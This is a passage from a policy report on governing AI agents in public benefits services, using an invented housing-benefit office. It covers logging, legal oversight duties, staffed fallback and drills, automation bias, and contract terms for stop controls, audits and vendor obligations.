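Following this advice too strictly would defeat the purpose of the trace. If the trace records only that the agent changed "an address", staff can't check whether it wrote the right one. But the trace doesn't have to contain the changed details if the benefits register keeps the old and new versions of each entry, because it can point to them. The housing office could therefore log the claimant number and the version of the register entry every time, and leave bank details and medical information in the files they came from. It should also log who looks at the traces, since a curious employee could use them to look up a neighbour.

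Storing records is cheap compared with the staff time needed to use them. If an office handles 1,000 requests a day, with 15 steps per request and two kilobytes per step, the bare record comes to 30 megabytes a day. Keeping the full text sent to the model at each step, at about 100 kilobytes, brings the total to around 1.5 gigabytes a day, or 375 gigabytes in a year of 250 working days. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's records would cost about $7.50 a month, though monitoring products that make logs searchable can cost far more. By comparison, checking ten address changes twice a day, at two minutes each, takes 40 minutes of staff time a day.

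The office should keep a complete record of the agent's actions, since cost is a weak argument against doing so. It should limit how much text it stores, because recording all the content raises serious privacy concerns.

### How long to keep the record

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An organisation that uses such a system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider has a similar duty for the logs it controls. For systems that decide on benefits, these rules now start on 2 December 2027, along with the other postponed duties.

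For these systems, the Act describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, but it doesn't list the fields they must contain. A vendor could therefore comply with the Act and still supply logs from which nobody could reconstruct Ms Ahmed's case.

Six months is also too short for a benefits office. When Michigan's agency stopped making fraud findings automatically, it had to re-examine findings that were already up to 22 months old, and Australia was still compensating people for Robodebt more than a decade after the scheme began. But data protection law doesn't let an office keep personal data indefinitely just in case it's useful.

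The office can deal with this by setting different retention periods for different parts of the record. It might keep the bare trace for as long as the case file, and delete the full text and the model's reasoning after six months unless an appeal, investigation or court case is still open. The Government of Canada reminds departments that their logs are subject to the rules on record keeping and preserving evidence for litigation.

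### The record of what staff do

A trace that records which official approved a payment cut, and how long they took, is also a record of that person's work. The office needs some of this information to know who is responsible for each decision and whether officials still read the proposals. But if managers also use it to rank individuals, officials have a reason to leave proposals open without reading them, or to reject a few good ones to look careful. The office could then learn very little from the records about whether the checks work.

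One reasonable compromise is to report approval times and rejection rates for the whole team, and to look up an individual's record only after a specific complaint or incident. In some countries the office can't decide this alone. German staff councils, for example, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. Agreeing the rules with staff before launch is worthwhile even where this isn't required, because they are the most likely to notice the agent doing something odd, and they may not report it if they expect the log to be used against them.

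## Human fallback and what it takes to work

Staff can use a complete trace to find out what an agent did to Ms Ahmed's claim, but they also need the authority and time to correct it. Human fallback is a staffed way to complete the service without the agent, for one person or for everyone. It works alongside human oversight, where people watch, approve or correct the agent while it runs. A vendor that promises a "human in the loop" could mean any of six arrangements, each of which leaves some cases unsolved. The examples come from the invented housing-benefit office.

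| Arrangement | What people do | A case it does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Confirm or reject an action before it takes effect | The agent overlooks Mr Silva's request, so no proposal ever reaches an official |
| Escalation | Take over a single case from the agent | The agent reads a monthly payslip as weekly, sees no problem and passes nothing on |
| Stop control | Pause or disable the agent from outside | The agent stops at noon, but the addresses it got wrong that morning are still wrong |
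| Reversal | Undo completed actions | The office thinks a benefit cut was correct and the tenant disagrees |
| Appeal | Have someone new look at a disputed decision | A tribunal agrees with the tenant in March, but the rent was due in January |
| Manual running | Do all the work without the agent | One claimant can't explain her custody arrangements to the agent, and switching it off would delay everyone else |

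Escalation to staff is weakest when only the agent can start it, because claimants whose problem the agent fails to recognise can't get past it. They should be able to reach staff just by asking, and by phone or at a counter if the agent is down. Appeals can correct individual cases without fixing the system that produced them. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal kept correcting individual cases while the scheme continued.

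### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so a single official may approve a benefit cut.

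The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the public body itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the body has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Both articles apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027. These rules still apply if an official approves every decision. For example, the European Commission classes a system that only recommends unemployment benefit decisions to a case handler as high-risk.

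Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as where a law authorises the decision and protects people's interests. A benefit cut has a significant effect of this kind, so the housing office would argue that the decision is not solely automated because an official approves it. That argument holds only if the official really decides. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By similar reasoning, Article 22 may still apply if an official approves every proposal within five seconds.

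Article 22 could still change, because the EU is revising the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the proposed changes to the article. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament.

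In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 presumes that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and train operators regularly on the specific system. They must give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and they may adapt an existing appeals process to do so. A fail-safe that limits serious harm is required only "when practicable", so agencies have a lot of discretion over both appeals and fail-safes.

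### Pausing an agent and reopening its cases

An agent may be halfway through a task when someone stops it. Suppose the housing agent has changed Ms Ahmed's address in the benefits register but not yet in the payment system. If it freezes there, the two systems hold different addresses, and nobody notices until a letter goes to the wrong one. A good stop control uses the software that checks the agent's permissions to block new actions, finishes or cancels the action in progress, and lists unfinished tasks for staff. Revoking the agent's login is a cruder backup in case the first control fails.

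The Government of Canada gives a hypothetical example of an agent that closes tickets when it should only draft replies. In the safer design, the agent pauses, and employees reopen the affected tickets with a simple step they tested before launch.

Pausing the agent prevents further closures, but it doesn't help clients whose tickets have already closed. They are worse off than people still in the queue, because no staff expect to do anything more for them. Someone has to take the list of closures from the log, reopen each case and check what the client received.

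In the housing office, a reopened request should return to its original place in the queue, and the office should extend any deadline that ran out while the request was closed. If the agent closed 60 requests in a morning and each took five minutes to reopen, reopening them all would take five hours. A bulk command would be faster, as long as it reopens only the requests the agent closed.

### How many staff the office needs

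The EU and US rules can both oblige a public body to switch a system off, but neither specifies how many people must be ready to do the system's work. The public body can calculate that number from the number of requests, the minutes each takes and the length of a working day. In an invented example, each member of staff has six hours (360 minutes) a day for casework.

On a normal day the agent escalates 80 of 1,000 requests (8%), and each takes staff 20 minutes. That makes 1,600 minutes of work, enough for 4.4 people, so the office needs five. If the agent stops and staff handle all 1,000 requests by hand at 12 minutes each, they have 12,000 minutes of work, and the office needs 34 people.

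Those five people handle only escalated cases. In the earlier estimate, the agent also produces 800 letters, address changes and payment proposals a day for staff to check. At two minutes each, these checks add 1,600 minutes of work a day, so the two jobs together need nine people. A team of ten would seem large enough to its manager.

If the agent stops, ten people can handle 300 requests a day by hand, so the backlog grows by 700 a day and reaches 3,500 after five working days. The backlog clears slowly even after the agent restarts, because each request the agent handles still takes an average of 3.2 minutes of staff time for escalations and checks, and the ten have only 400 minutes a day to spare. They can therefore take on 125 extra requests a day and need 28 working days to clear the backlog.

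Stopping a single action takes much less extra staff time than stopping the agent completely. If only address changes stop, staff have to make 80 a day by hand. That takes 960 minutes but saves 160 minutes of checking, so the team needs an extra 800 minutes a day. This is still twice what it has to spare, but two borrowed colleagues would cover the difference. The assessment should include a staffing figure for each partial stop as well as for a complete one.

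All these figures are for staff who are at work. If 15% of staff are usually on leave or ill, the office needs 40 people on its list to have about 34 at work.

### Which cases come first

With ten staff and no agent, 700 of each day's 1,000 requests will have to wait. Handling requests in order of arrival is easy to defend, but it gives a tenant with an eviction hearing on Friday the same priority as someone who wants a copy of an old letter.

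A better rule is for staff to divide each case's harm per minute of waiting by the minutes of work it needs, and start with the case that scores highest. Operations researchers call this Smith's rule, and it keeps total harm lowest. Suppose a stopped payment does 12 units of harm for every minute it waits and takes 20 minutes to fix, while a missing letter does one unit a minute and takes five minutes. If staff deal with the payment first, the letter waits 20 minutes longer, which adds 20 units of harm. If they deal with the letter first, the payment waits five minutes longer, which adds 60, so the payment should go first.

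Smith's rule assumes that harm builds up steadily, which is wrong for an eviction. A tenant may suffer little from waiting between Tuesday and Thursday, but lose their home if the wait lasts until Saturday. So the office should begin with cases that risk serious, irreversible harm, such as eviction or danger from a former partner, and take those with the earliest deadlines first. It can then follow Smith's rule for the rest. It should also reserve perhaps 30 of the 300 daily places for the oldest requests, so that minor ones don't wait forever.

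Harm here has to mean hardship rather than money. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food benefits programme. The simulated reviewers start with the error category with the largest historical total, check every case the AI has flagged there, then move to the next. This order is sensible for reducing incorrect payments, but in a fallback queue it could leave someone with a small award and an eviction date near the back.

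Sorting the requests also takes time. At a minute each, reading them would take 1,000 minutes, more than a quarter of the team's day. The online form could instead ask whether a payment has stopped, whether there is an eviction date and whether anyone is in danger, and ordinary software could sort the answers. Using a second AI system to rank the claims would create a new risk to assess. The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include systems that assess people's eligibility for income support and prioritise their applications when capacity is short.

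### How often people approve wrong advice

An official who approves payment changes is useful only if they notice the wrong ones. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people recruited online checked AI suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether good work earned a bonus. People who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

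Many approval screens have the same flaw as the harder version of that task. Approving takes one click, while rejecting means finding the right figure and explaining the problem. The housing office could ask the official to type in the weekly income from the payslip before the screen shows the agent's figure, so the work is the same whether the agent is right or wrong. An extra minute on each of 120 proposals a day would take two hours, a third of one person's casework time.

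*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The two groups differ in many ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of training. The experiment also covered only errors from following wrong advice. Officials may also miss something because the agent failed to mention it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a known problem with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring work.

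*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks that matched their own work. The evidence closest to a benefits office is consistent with this pattern. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models access to SNAP as a queue, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

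Housing officials are experts in their work, so they may do better than online recruits. But an expert with 120 proposals to clear in a morning may be less careful than one in a study, and none of these results gives a catch rate that the office can simply adopt. The SNAP simulation only assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine. If six of the agent's 120 daily payment proposals were wrong, that rate would still let through about 300 wrong payments a year.

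### Skills that people stop using

The Government of Canada warns that employees who hand decisions to agents may become less practised at core tasks and slower to notice when something is wrong. Its guide gives no figures for this. Some of the best-known evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

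The decline might be smaller or larger in a benefits office, because reading a payslip is not much like spotting a growth on a screen. Even a modest decline would affect the staffing plan. If people who have lost practice take 15 minutes for each request instead of 12, the office needs 42 staff to replace the agent instead of 34. That figure doesn't account for any extra mistakes they make.

The ten people who stay with the service may also lose the skill, since they mostly see unusual cases and finished drafts. They need to work through ordinary claims from start to finish.

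### Regular manual work and drills

Suppose the office had 34 caseworkers before it deployed the agent, keeps ten, and moves the other 24 to different jobs in the city. If each of the 24 returns for one day a month and handles 30 requests by hand, they complete 720 requests a month. They also keep their logins and learn about changes to the rules. If the agent processes the same 720 requests in shadow mode, the office can also compare it with experienced staff every month.

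Besides keeping staff in practice through manual work, the office can run drills to test whether the whole arrangement works. It might switch the agent off for half a day, measure how long the stop takes, check whether the list of unfinished tasks is complete, and count how many requests staff finish. It may also find more basic problems, such as a payment system that now accepts changes only from the agent. Without the reserve, ten people would finish 150 of the 500 requests that arrive in half a day and need about three days to catch up. The first drill should therefore take place in a quiet week, with urgent cases protected.

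A drill also shows how many of the reserve staff actually turn up. If only 15 of the 24 can leave their other work, the office has 25 people, who can handle 750 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 250 a day. The manager can then arrange more cover or plan for the shortfall.

Planting errors in some proposals can show whether officials notice faults, which an announced stop can't do. Software must remove these proposals before any payment changes. If officials catch 15 of 20, the observed catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Several months of results would narrow the range. The office should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when.

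### Whether fallback cancels the savings

A city can keep 34 people ready and still save staff time by using the agent. In the example, the 24 former caseworkers spend about one day in 20 on housing benefit, equivalent to 1.2 full-time posts. With the core team of ten, the service uses 11.2 posts instead of 34. This frees nearly 23 posts' worth of time for other work, before counting the agent's costs.

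The objection is stronger if the city meant to save money by cutting those jobs. It can't recall people it has dismissed, and new recruits would need training while the backlog grew. The city may still decide that the larger saving is worth the risk, but its business case should then include the harm from a five-day stop and the 28 working days of recovery.

A small council may not have 24 suitable people in other departments. It could agree with neighbouring councils to lend each other staff, as long as they don't all depend on the same agent. If they did, one faulty update could stop the service in every council at once, leaving none with staff to lend. Some councils will only be able to afford fallback for urgent cases. That can be reasonable if the agent's tasks are minor. Otherwise, it is a reason to give the agent fewer tasks.

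### Whether the reviewer only takes the blame

Another objection is that the official who approves the agent's proposals is there mainly so that the city has someone to blame. Suppose a manager expects one official to clear 120 payment proposals in an hour. With only 30 seconds for each, the official approves a mistaken cut to someone's payment. The trace records the official as the approver, although no one could have checked that many payslips in the time.

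This is a fair criticism of many possible arrangements, and the law only partly addresses it. Article 26 makes the organisation responsible for giving overseers authority and support, but does not set a minimum time for each decision. The office can set its own minimum and let the queue grow when too few staff are available to meet it. The trace should record how many proposals were waiting and how many staff were on duty, so that an investigator can tell whether the official or the manager was responsible for an error.

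Officials also need to be able to reject a proposal without asking permission, see the original documents, and pause the agent's payment proposals if several look wrong. If they can do none of these, the approval step gives claimants little protection, and the office should assess the risk as if the agent acted alone. Even a well-supported reviewer can't catch every fault. In Michigan, investigators applied the same faulty rules as the software, and more time per case might not have helped them much.

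### Surges in demand

All the staffing figures so far assume 1,000 requests a day, but AI may change how many people apply and how much they write. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, a paper published by the research organisation GovAI, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which the public's use of AI strained a government service. They searched 12 countries with the help of language models, started from 2,288 candidate services, and included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 cases (69%). Nine of the 84 cases concerned benefits and social protection.

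In 87% of the cases, people had used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. There was little sign so far of agents navigating government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. Caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, which the courts largely blamed on AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

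The evidence does not establish that AI caused these surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan make no causal claim, and they describe the strain so far as moderate. For a staffing plan, the cause matters less than the size. If the housing office had the German courts' 55% increase, and longer letters raised the manual handling time from 12 to 18 minutes (an invented figure), its plan for a complete stop would look like this:

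| Requests a day | Minutes each | Staff needed without the agent | Daily growth in backlog with ten staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 34 | 700 |
| 1,550 | 12 | 52 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 50 | 800 |
| 1,550 | 18 | 78 | 1,350 |

The office might not notice the problem while the agent is running, because the agent could handle most of the extra requests and the service would seem to be coping well. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded by introducing AI tools of their own. Each increase the agent absorbs widens the gap between what it does and what staff could do without it, so a fallback plan that was adequate at launch can fail a year later even though nobody has left.

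A public body can't close that gap in the middle of a surge. New staff need budgets and training, and redesigning a service may require agreement between several departments or a change in the law. Governments can act much faster by discouraging applications with fees, caps on requests or compulsory appointments. Schmitz and his co-authors expect such measures to work in most cases, but they fall hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with computers. Limits on the number of requests also do nothing about a single 4,000-page letter, and compulsory appointments would take up the time of the staff who have to replace the agent.

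The researchers recommend checking in advance which services are most exposed, using digital identity to enforce fair limits per person, and finding out which restrictions are legal, since many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications. The housing office could also use short, structured forms for routine changes, with free text only where a claimant needs to explain something. Every few months, it should repeat the staffing calculation using current volumes and handling times from the monthly manual work, and it should enlarge the reserve before it lets the agent take on more.

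## How to write the demands into a contract

The fictional housing-benefit office's fallback plan assumes that the agent will stop when an official tells it to and that the vendor will supply a list of unfinished tasks. Unless the contract requires both, the vendor can refuse or charge extra. The office therefore has to turn its assessment findings into contract terms, worded so that an official with no legal training can tell whether the vendor has met them.

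### From a finding to a clause

Suppose a draft contract obliges the vendor to "ensure appropriate human oversight". One vendor might show officials each payslip next to the agent's figure. Another might add a button that approves 120 payment changes at once, and claim to have met the clause just as well. A version that the office can test might read:

> No payment changes until a named official has approved that particular change. The approval screen shows the agent's figure beside the document it came from. If nobody decides within two working days, the payment stays the same and the proposal goes to the team leader. Before launch, the office will submit 50 changes without approval, and the system must block all 50.

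A complete clause has a requirement, a measure, evidence, a deadline and a remedy. For the fault in which the agent changed Mr Silva's address instead of Ms Ahmed's, the requirement is that the software blocks an address change whenever the claimant number on the request differs from the one on the file. The measure is how many mismatched changes get through in a test of 300, and the limit is zero. As evidence, the vendor delivers the traces from that test rather than a summary of them. The traces are due before the agent changes any real address, and again before each new model or set of instructions goes live. If the vendor does not meet the clause, address changes stay off and the city does not pay for them.

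Vendors and buyers tend to leave remedies out of the contract, perhaps because it is awkward to discuss failure with a company before hiring it. Without a remedy, the office has few options between a letter of complaint and a lawsuit.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) starts from ethical principles instead of findings. It turns each principle into a requirement about how people and the system interact, then into a contract clause. The requirements fall into five groups: transparency and explainability, human oversight and control, user competence and cognitive load, accountability and traceability, and adaptivity and predictability. One sample clause would let staff override every recommendation and require the system to log both the recommendation and the final decision. This is much better than asking for "appropriate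 oversight", but it doesn't specify how quickly an override must work or what happens if the log is missing.

The scheme is conceptual, and testing it is left to future work. It is probably most useful for finding gaps, since an assessment covers only the faults that somebody thought of. Of the scheme's groups, the housing office would most likely have overlooked cognitive load. The office could require that trained officials, given 20 sample proposals each, can check one in two minutes on average and still catch the planted errors. The vendor would then have a reason to design a readable screen.

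### Market questions, minimum requirements and scores

*Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), a cheat sheet from the Open Contracting Partnership, advises buyers to describe the problem and let vendors propose solutions. It suggests asking whether a vendor can show the product working in a similar agency, and what model updates will cost. Before the tender, the housing office could also send vendors its draft terms and ask which ones they would refuse and what each would add to the price. If every vendor refuses a one-minute stop, the term may be unrealistic, or the products may not be ready for this service.

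Abbasi and colleagues distinguish mandatory requirements from criteria that earn points. If a stop control is worth 5 points out of 100, a vendor without one can make up those points with a slightly lower price, and the city ends up with an agent it cannot stop. The minimum requirements should therefore include everything the office would refuse to launch without, including the trace and the block on unapproved payments. Points suit qualities that come in degrees, such as how clearly the approval screen is laid out.

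The office should fix the criteria and their weights before it opens the bids, and some of the criteria should concern the agent itself. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with city employees about how they buy AI. One procurement specialist showed the interviewers a scoring screen on which ten evaluators had rated vendors on criteria such as the project team's qualifications and the project plan. A well-qualified team could still supply an agent that opens the wrong file. The interviewers also found that vendors did not report basic facts about their systems unless asked. In one chatbot purchase, the risk of wrong answers never came up.

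### A demonstration on the buyer's own cases

Vendors pick the cases they demonstrate. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends having competing products do the same task (a "bake-off") and running a paid trial before full deployment. The trial needs its own small contract, because the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not use paywalled systems until they had signed one. If a vendor offers the trial free, the buyer should ask what the vendor normally charges.

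The housing office could test every bidder's agent on the same 100 made-up claimants, including 20 for whom the right action is to do nothing. If one agent gets 94 right and another 90, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the office should not choose between them on that basis. A trial this small is better at revealing serious faults, such as a letter that quotes someone else's income.

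### An acceptance test that a good vendor can pass

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require the vendor to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The clauses propose no thresholds, and a badly chosen one can be unfair to the vendor.

Suppose the office will tolerate serious errors in up to 1% of cases and requires a test run of 300 cases without one. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass only 5% of the time, so the office is well protected. But an agent with half that error rate would pass only 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰), so its vendor would either raise the price to cover the risk of failing or not bid.

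A larger test that allows a few errors is fairer to both sides. With 3,000 cases and a limit of 20 serious errors, the 1% agent still passes only about 4% of the time, while the 0.5% agent passes about 92% of the time. The larger test costs more, so the office should reserve it for actions that justify the expense. The contract should allow no errors on rules that ordinary software enforces, such as the block on unapproved payments, because software that works should block every attempt.

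The buyer also has to decide when the agent has passed. Under the EU clauses, delivery occurs when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's template for government departments, *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, has an optional clause that requires the buyer's written approval by a set date. If the system fails, the buyer can end the contract. Another option lets the buyer end the contract after testing for any reason and pay only what was due by then.

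### Payment, audit, suspension and exit

Staged payment gives the vendor a reason to keep working after launch. The housing office might pay 10% when the trace feed works, 40% on acceptance, 30% after three months of live service and 20% after the first successful fallback drill. These percentages are invented, and a small firm may need more at the start to pay its staff.

The Open Contracting Partnership also recommends paying for outcomes, and gives "Reduce documentation time by 40%" as a better requirement than a list of features. In a benefits office, an agent could meet that target by writing letters quickly but with the wrong deadline. The office would have to pair the target with a limit on the number of corrections and reopened cases.

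The EU clauses offer workable terms for audits. The buyer may audit the vendor once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor, and also covers the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach. The definition of "substantial modification" needs tightening, because it excludes changes that the vendor planned in its initial conformity assessment. A vendor might list regular model updates there and so avoid the extra audits. To prevent this, the city can specify that every new model version allows an additional audit.

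An audit takes weeks, so the office also needs the right to suspend any single action immediately, without first proving that the vendor broke the contract. The Australian template gives a vendor five days to explain how it will fix a problem. That is a reasonable time for finding the cause, provided the agent has stopped changing addresses in the meantime.

The Open Contracting Partnership recommends a right to terminate with 60 to 90 days' notice. Buying a replacement may take longer, so the vendor should also agree to keep the service running at the same price until the replacement is ready. The contract must also list what the vendor has to return. The EU clauses cover the logs and the data sets used in development, but may not cover the agent's instructions or stored notes. By default, the Australian template requires the vendor to destroy the buyer's AI data sets when the contract ends,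 unless they are official records. A city that copied this default could lose evidence that a claimant needs for an appeal.

### A sample schedule for the housing-benefit agent

The schedule below is an example written for this report, and its limits are invented. A lawyer would have to fit it to local law and the rest of the contract.

| Subject | What the vendor must do | Evidence | Deadline | If the vendor fails |
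|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name the model and version, every tool the agent can call and every subcontractor; give serious errors by type of claim; write "unknown" where it does not know | Signed form and the test records behind it | With the bid, then 20 working days before any planned change | The actions concerned stay off |
| Trace access | Send the city its own copy of every step in an agreed open format | Each month, staff reconstruct 20 cases from the traces alone | Within one minute of each step | If the feed fails, the agent stops and the city pays nothing for that time |
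| Stop time | Block one action or all of them when an official uses the stop control; list unfinished tasks | The city times an unannounced test every three months | One minute to stop; 15 minutes for the list | The city may suspend the agent until it passes a new test |
| Escalation time | Put a case in the staff queue, with its documents, when the claimant asks or a listed condition applies | 50 test requests every three months, in several languages | Two minutes | Reduced fee; after a second failure, the agent may only draft letters |
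| Fallback drill | Help the city run without the agent for half a day, then restart it and fix any faults | Joint record of stop time, unfinished tasks and completed requests | Before the last instalment, then twice a year | The city withholds the instalment or that month's fee |
| Incident notice | Phone the duty official about any suspected wrong action or disclosure, including one at another customer with the same version | Time of the call, then a written report | Four hours from discovery; report in two working days | The city may suspend without paying; repeated lateness is a ground to terminate |
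| Data return | Hand over traces, instructions, settings and stored notes, then delete its copies | City staff open a trial export | Trial before launch and every year; full return within ten working days of the end | The city withholds the final payment |

The time limits should suit the service. With 80 address changes in an eight-hour day, the agent makes one about every six minutes, so stopping it within one minute will usually prevent the next change. A one-hour limit would let about ten more through. The four-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the vendor or a subcontractor first notices something wrong, so that the city does not have to wait nine days for a finished investigation, as the Philadelphia police did.

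A fee deduction is often too small to matter. Suppose the city pays 20,000 a month and deducts 5%, or 1,000, when a fault stops the agent for five days. If 3,500 requests pile up, clearing them by hand would take about 117 staff days and, at 200 a day, cost about 23,000. The contract could let the city recover such costs, up to a cap, when the vendor caused the stop. The right to suspend the agent helps claimants more, because it limits the harm while the city and the vendor argue about money.

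The vendor cannot keep all of these promises alone. If the model provider gives only two weeks' notice before withdrawing a version, the vendor cannot give the city 20 working days. The National Law Review recommends flow-down terms, which the vendor must also impose on its subcontractors, and advises customers to settle who is responsible when a model provider's terms conflict with their own. A large model provider may refuse to change anything for one city's vendor, but the vendor can still promise to run the city's tests on each new version and switch off any action that fails them.

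### Duties that stay with the public body

The vendor can put a case in the staff queue within two minutes, but the city has to make sure that somebody opens it. At 20 minutes each, 80 escalated cases a day require five people with six hours each for casework, regardless of the response times in the contract. The city also has to keep its reserve staff in practice, write and publish the benefit rules, keep its own records accurate, decide appeals, and appoint an official who answers the phone and has the power to stop the agent. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* directs its questions about fallback planning to the department that will use the system, rather than to procurement or IT staff.

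A city that neglects these duties can also lose its remedies. Under the Australian template, a missed service level does not count against the vendor if the buyer contributed significantly to it. If a drill fails because only three trained officials turn up, the vendor will say that its own part worked.

The contract should list only the city duties the vendor depends on, such as giving access to a test copy of the register and replying to change notices within ten days, because every further promise gives the vendor another possible excuse for not meeting its own obligations. The city's other duties belong in the assessment, where the official who approved the launch has to answer for them.

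### What the existing models offer

A city does not have to start from a blank page, but every published model leaves it some of the hard drafting.

| Model | Most useful parts | What the city still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's clauses | Logs, stop control, audit, documentation | Accuracy limits, oversight measures, acceptance, payment, liability |
| Open Contracting Partnership's guide | Order of the purchase, warning signs in old contracts, questions for each team | The wording of the clauses |
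| Kim and Kesari's advice to US states | Shorter terms, tests before renewal, more scrutiny for riskier systems | Limits suited to the service |
| Abbasi and colleagues' scheme | Staff workload, predictable behaviour, three types of clause | Numbers, deadlines and remedies |
| Digital Transformation Agency's template | Incident notice, approval of models, plans to cure faults | Service levels and a detailed specification |

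The EU clauses grew out of terms for buying algorithms that Amsterdam drew up in 2018, according to Naves's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence*. The Commission published the clauses in 2023 and revised them in 2025. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. A benefits agent needs the full version. The light version has no section on audits, according to a comparison published by the Oregon State Bar, so a city that used it would have to add audit rights itself.

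In 2023, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells made the most serious criticism of the EU model clauses in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calling them "primarily an empty regulatory shell" because they leave the substance to annexes that the buyer has to fill in. The annex on accuracy consists of one instruction, "Describe here the required levels of accuracy". The annexes on transparency and human oversight are just as short, and the one on security lists types of attack without setting a level of protection. Sanchez-Graells predicted that buyers would copy technical standards into the gaps or negotiate the content with vendors, and either way would end up following rules made by others. Few buyers have the skill to complete the annexes well, and those that do would hardly need the clauses.

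The 2025 revision did not resolve this. Sanchez-Graells found that it mostly tightened references to the AI Act, and that the new commentary on the clauses added little. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page listed no later version. The closest thing to a defence is the commentary's description of the clauses, quoted in the Oregon State Bar article, as "intended to apply until the AI Act is fully applicable". For benefits systems, that will now be in December 2027. Because the technical standards are late as well, buyers will have to fill in the annexes on their own for longer than planned.

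The criticism is right about the annexes but too harsh on the clauses as a whole. No central body could set one accuracy level for both a translation tool and a benefits agent, so some blanks are unavoidable. The rights to audit the vendor, stop the system and receive its logs are usable as written, although real-time access to the logs is optional. One flaw outside the annexes is that the clauses let the vendor judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, even though the public body answers for the harm.

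A library of worked-out options for each annex, which Sanchez-Graells asks for in the later post, would help most. Sanchez-Graells also wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them, arguing that contracts are a poor substitute for regulation. That may well be true for small buyers. But cities are signing contracts now, and even with such an authority, an office would still have to decide how fast its own agent must stop.

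The Australian government's template goes further. It requires the vendor to report incidents immediately, keep the logs accessible throughout the contract, and provide a stop control that the buyer can operate. But it has weaknesses for a service like this one. A vendor that learns of an incident or hazard must stop the whole system at once, which in the housing office could send 1,000 requests a day back to ten people without warning. The vendor needs approval for a model change only if the model would no longer meet the agreed requirements, so an update that misreads payslips could go live without approval unless the specification mentions versions or test results. One clause also requires the vendor to promise that its system "does not cause harm to any person", which no vendor can honestly do.

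Ordinary contracts are far from any of these models. For *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were standard boilerplate. Transparency accounted for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%, which is about 90 provisions, or fewer than one for every two contracts. These counts don't measure quality, and a standard clause about who pays for damage can matter a great deal after something goes wrong. Still, they suggest that many of these governments have no contractual right to find out whether the software treats people fairly.

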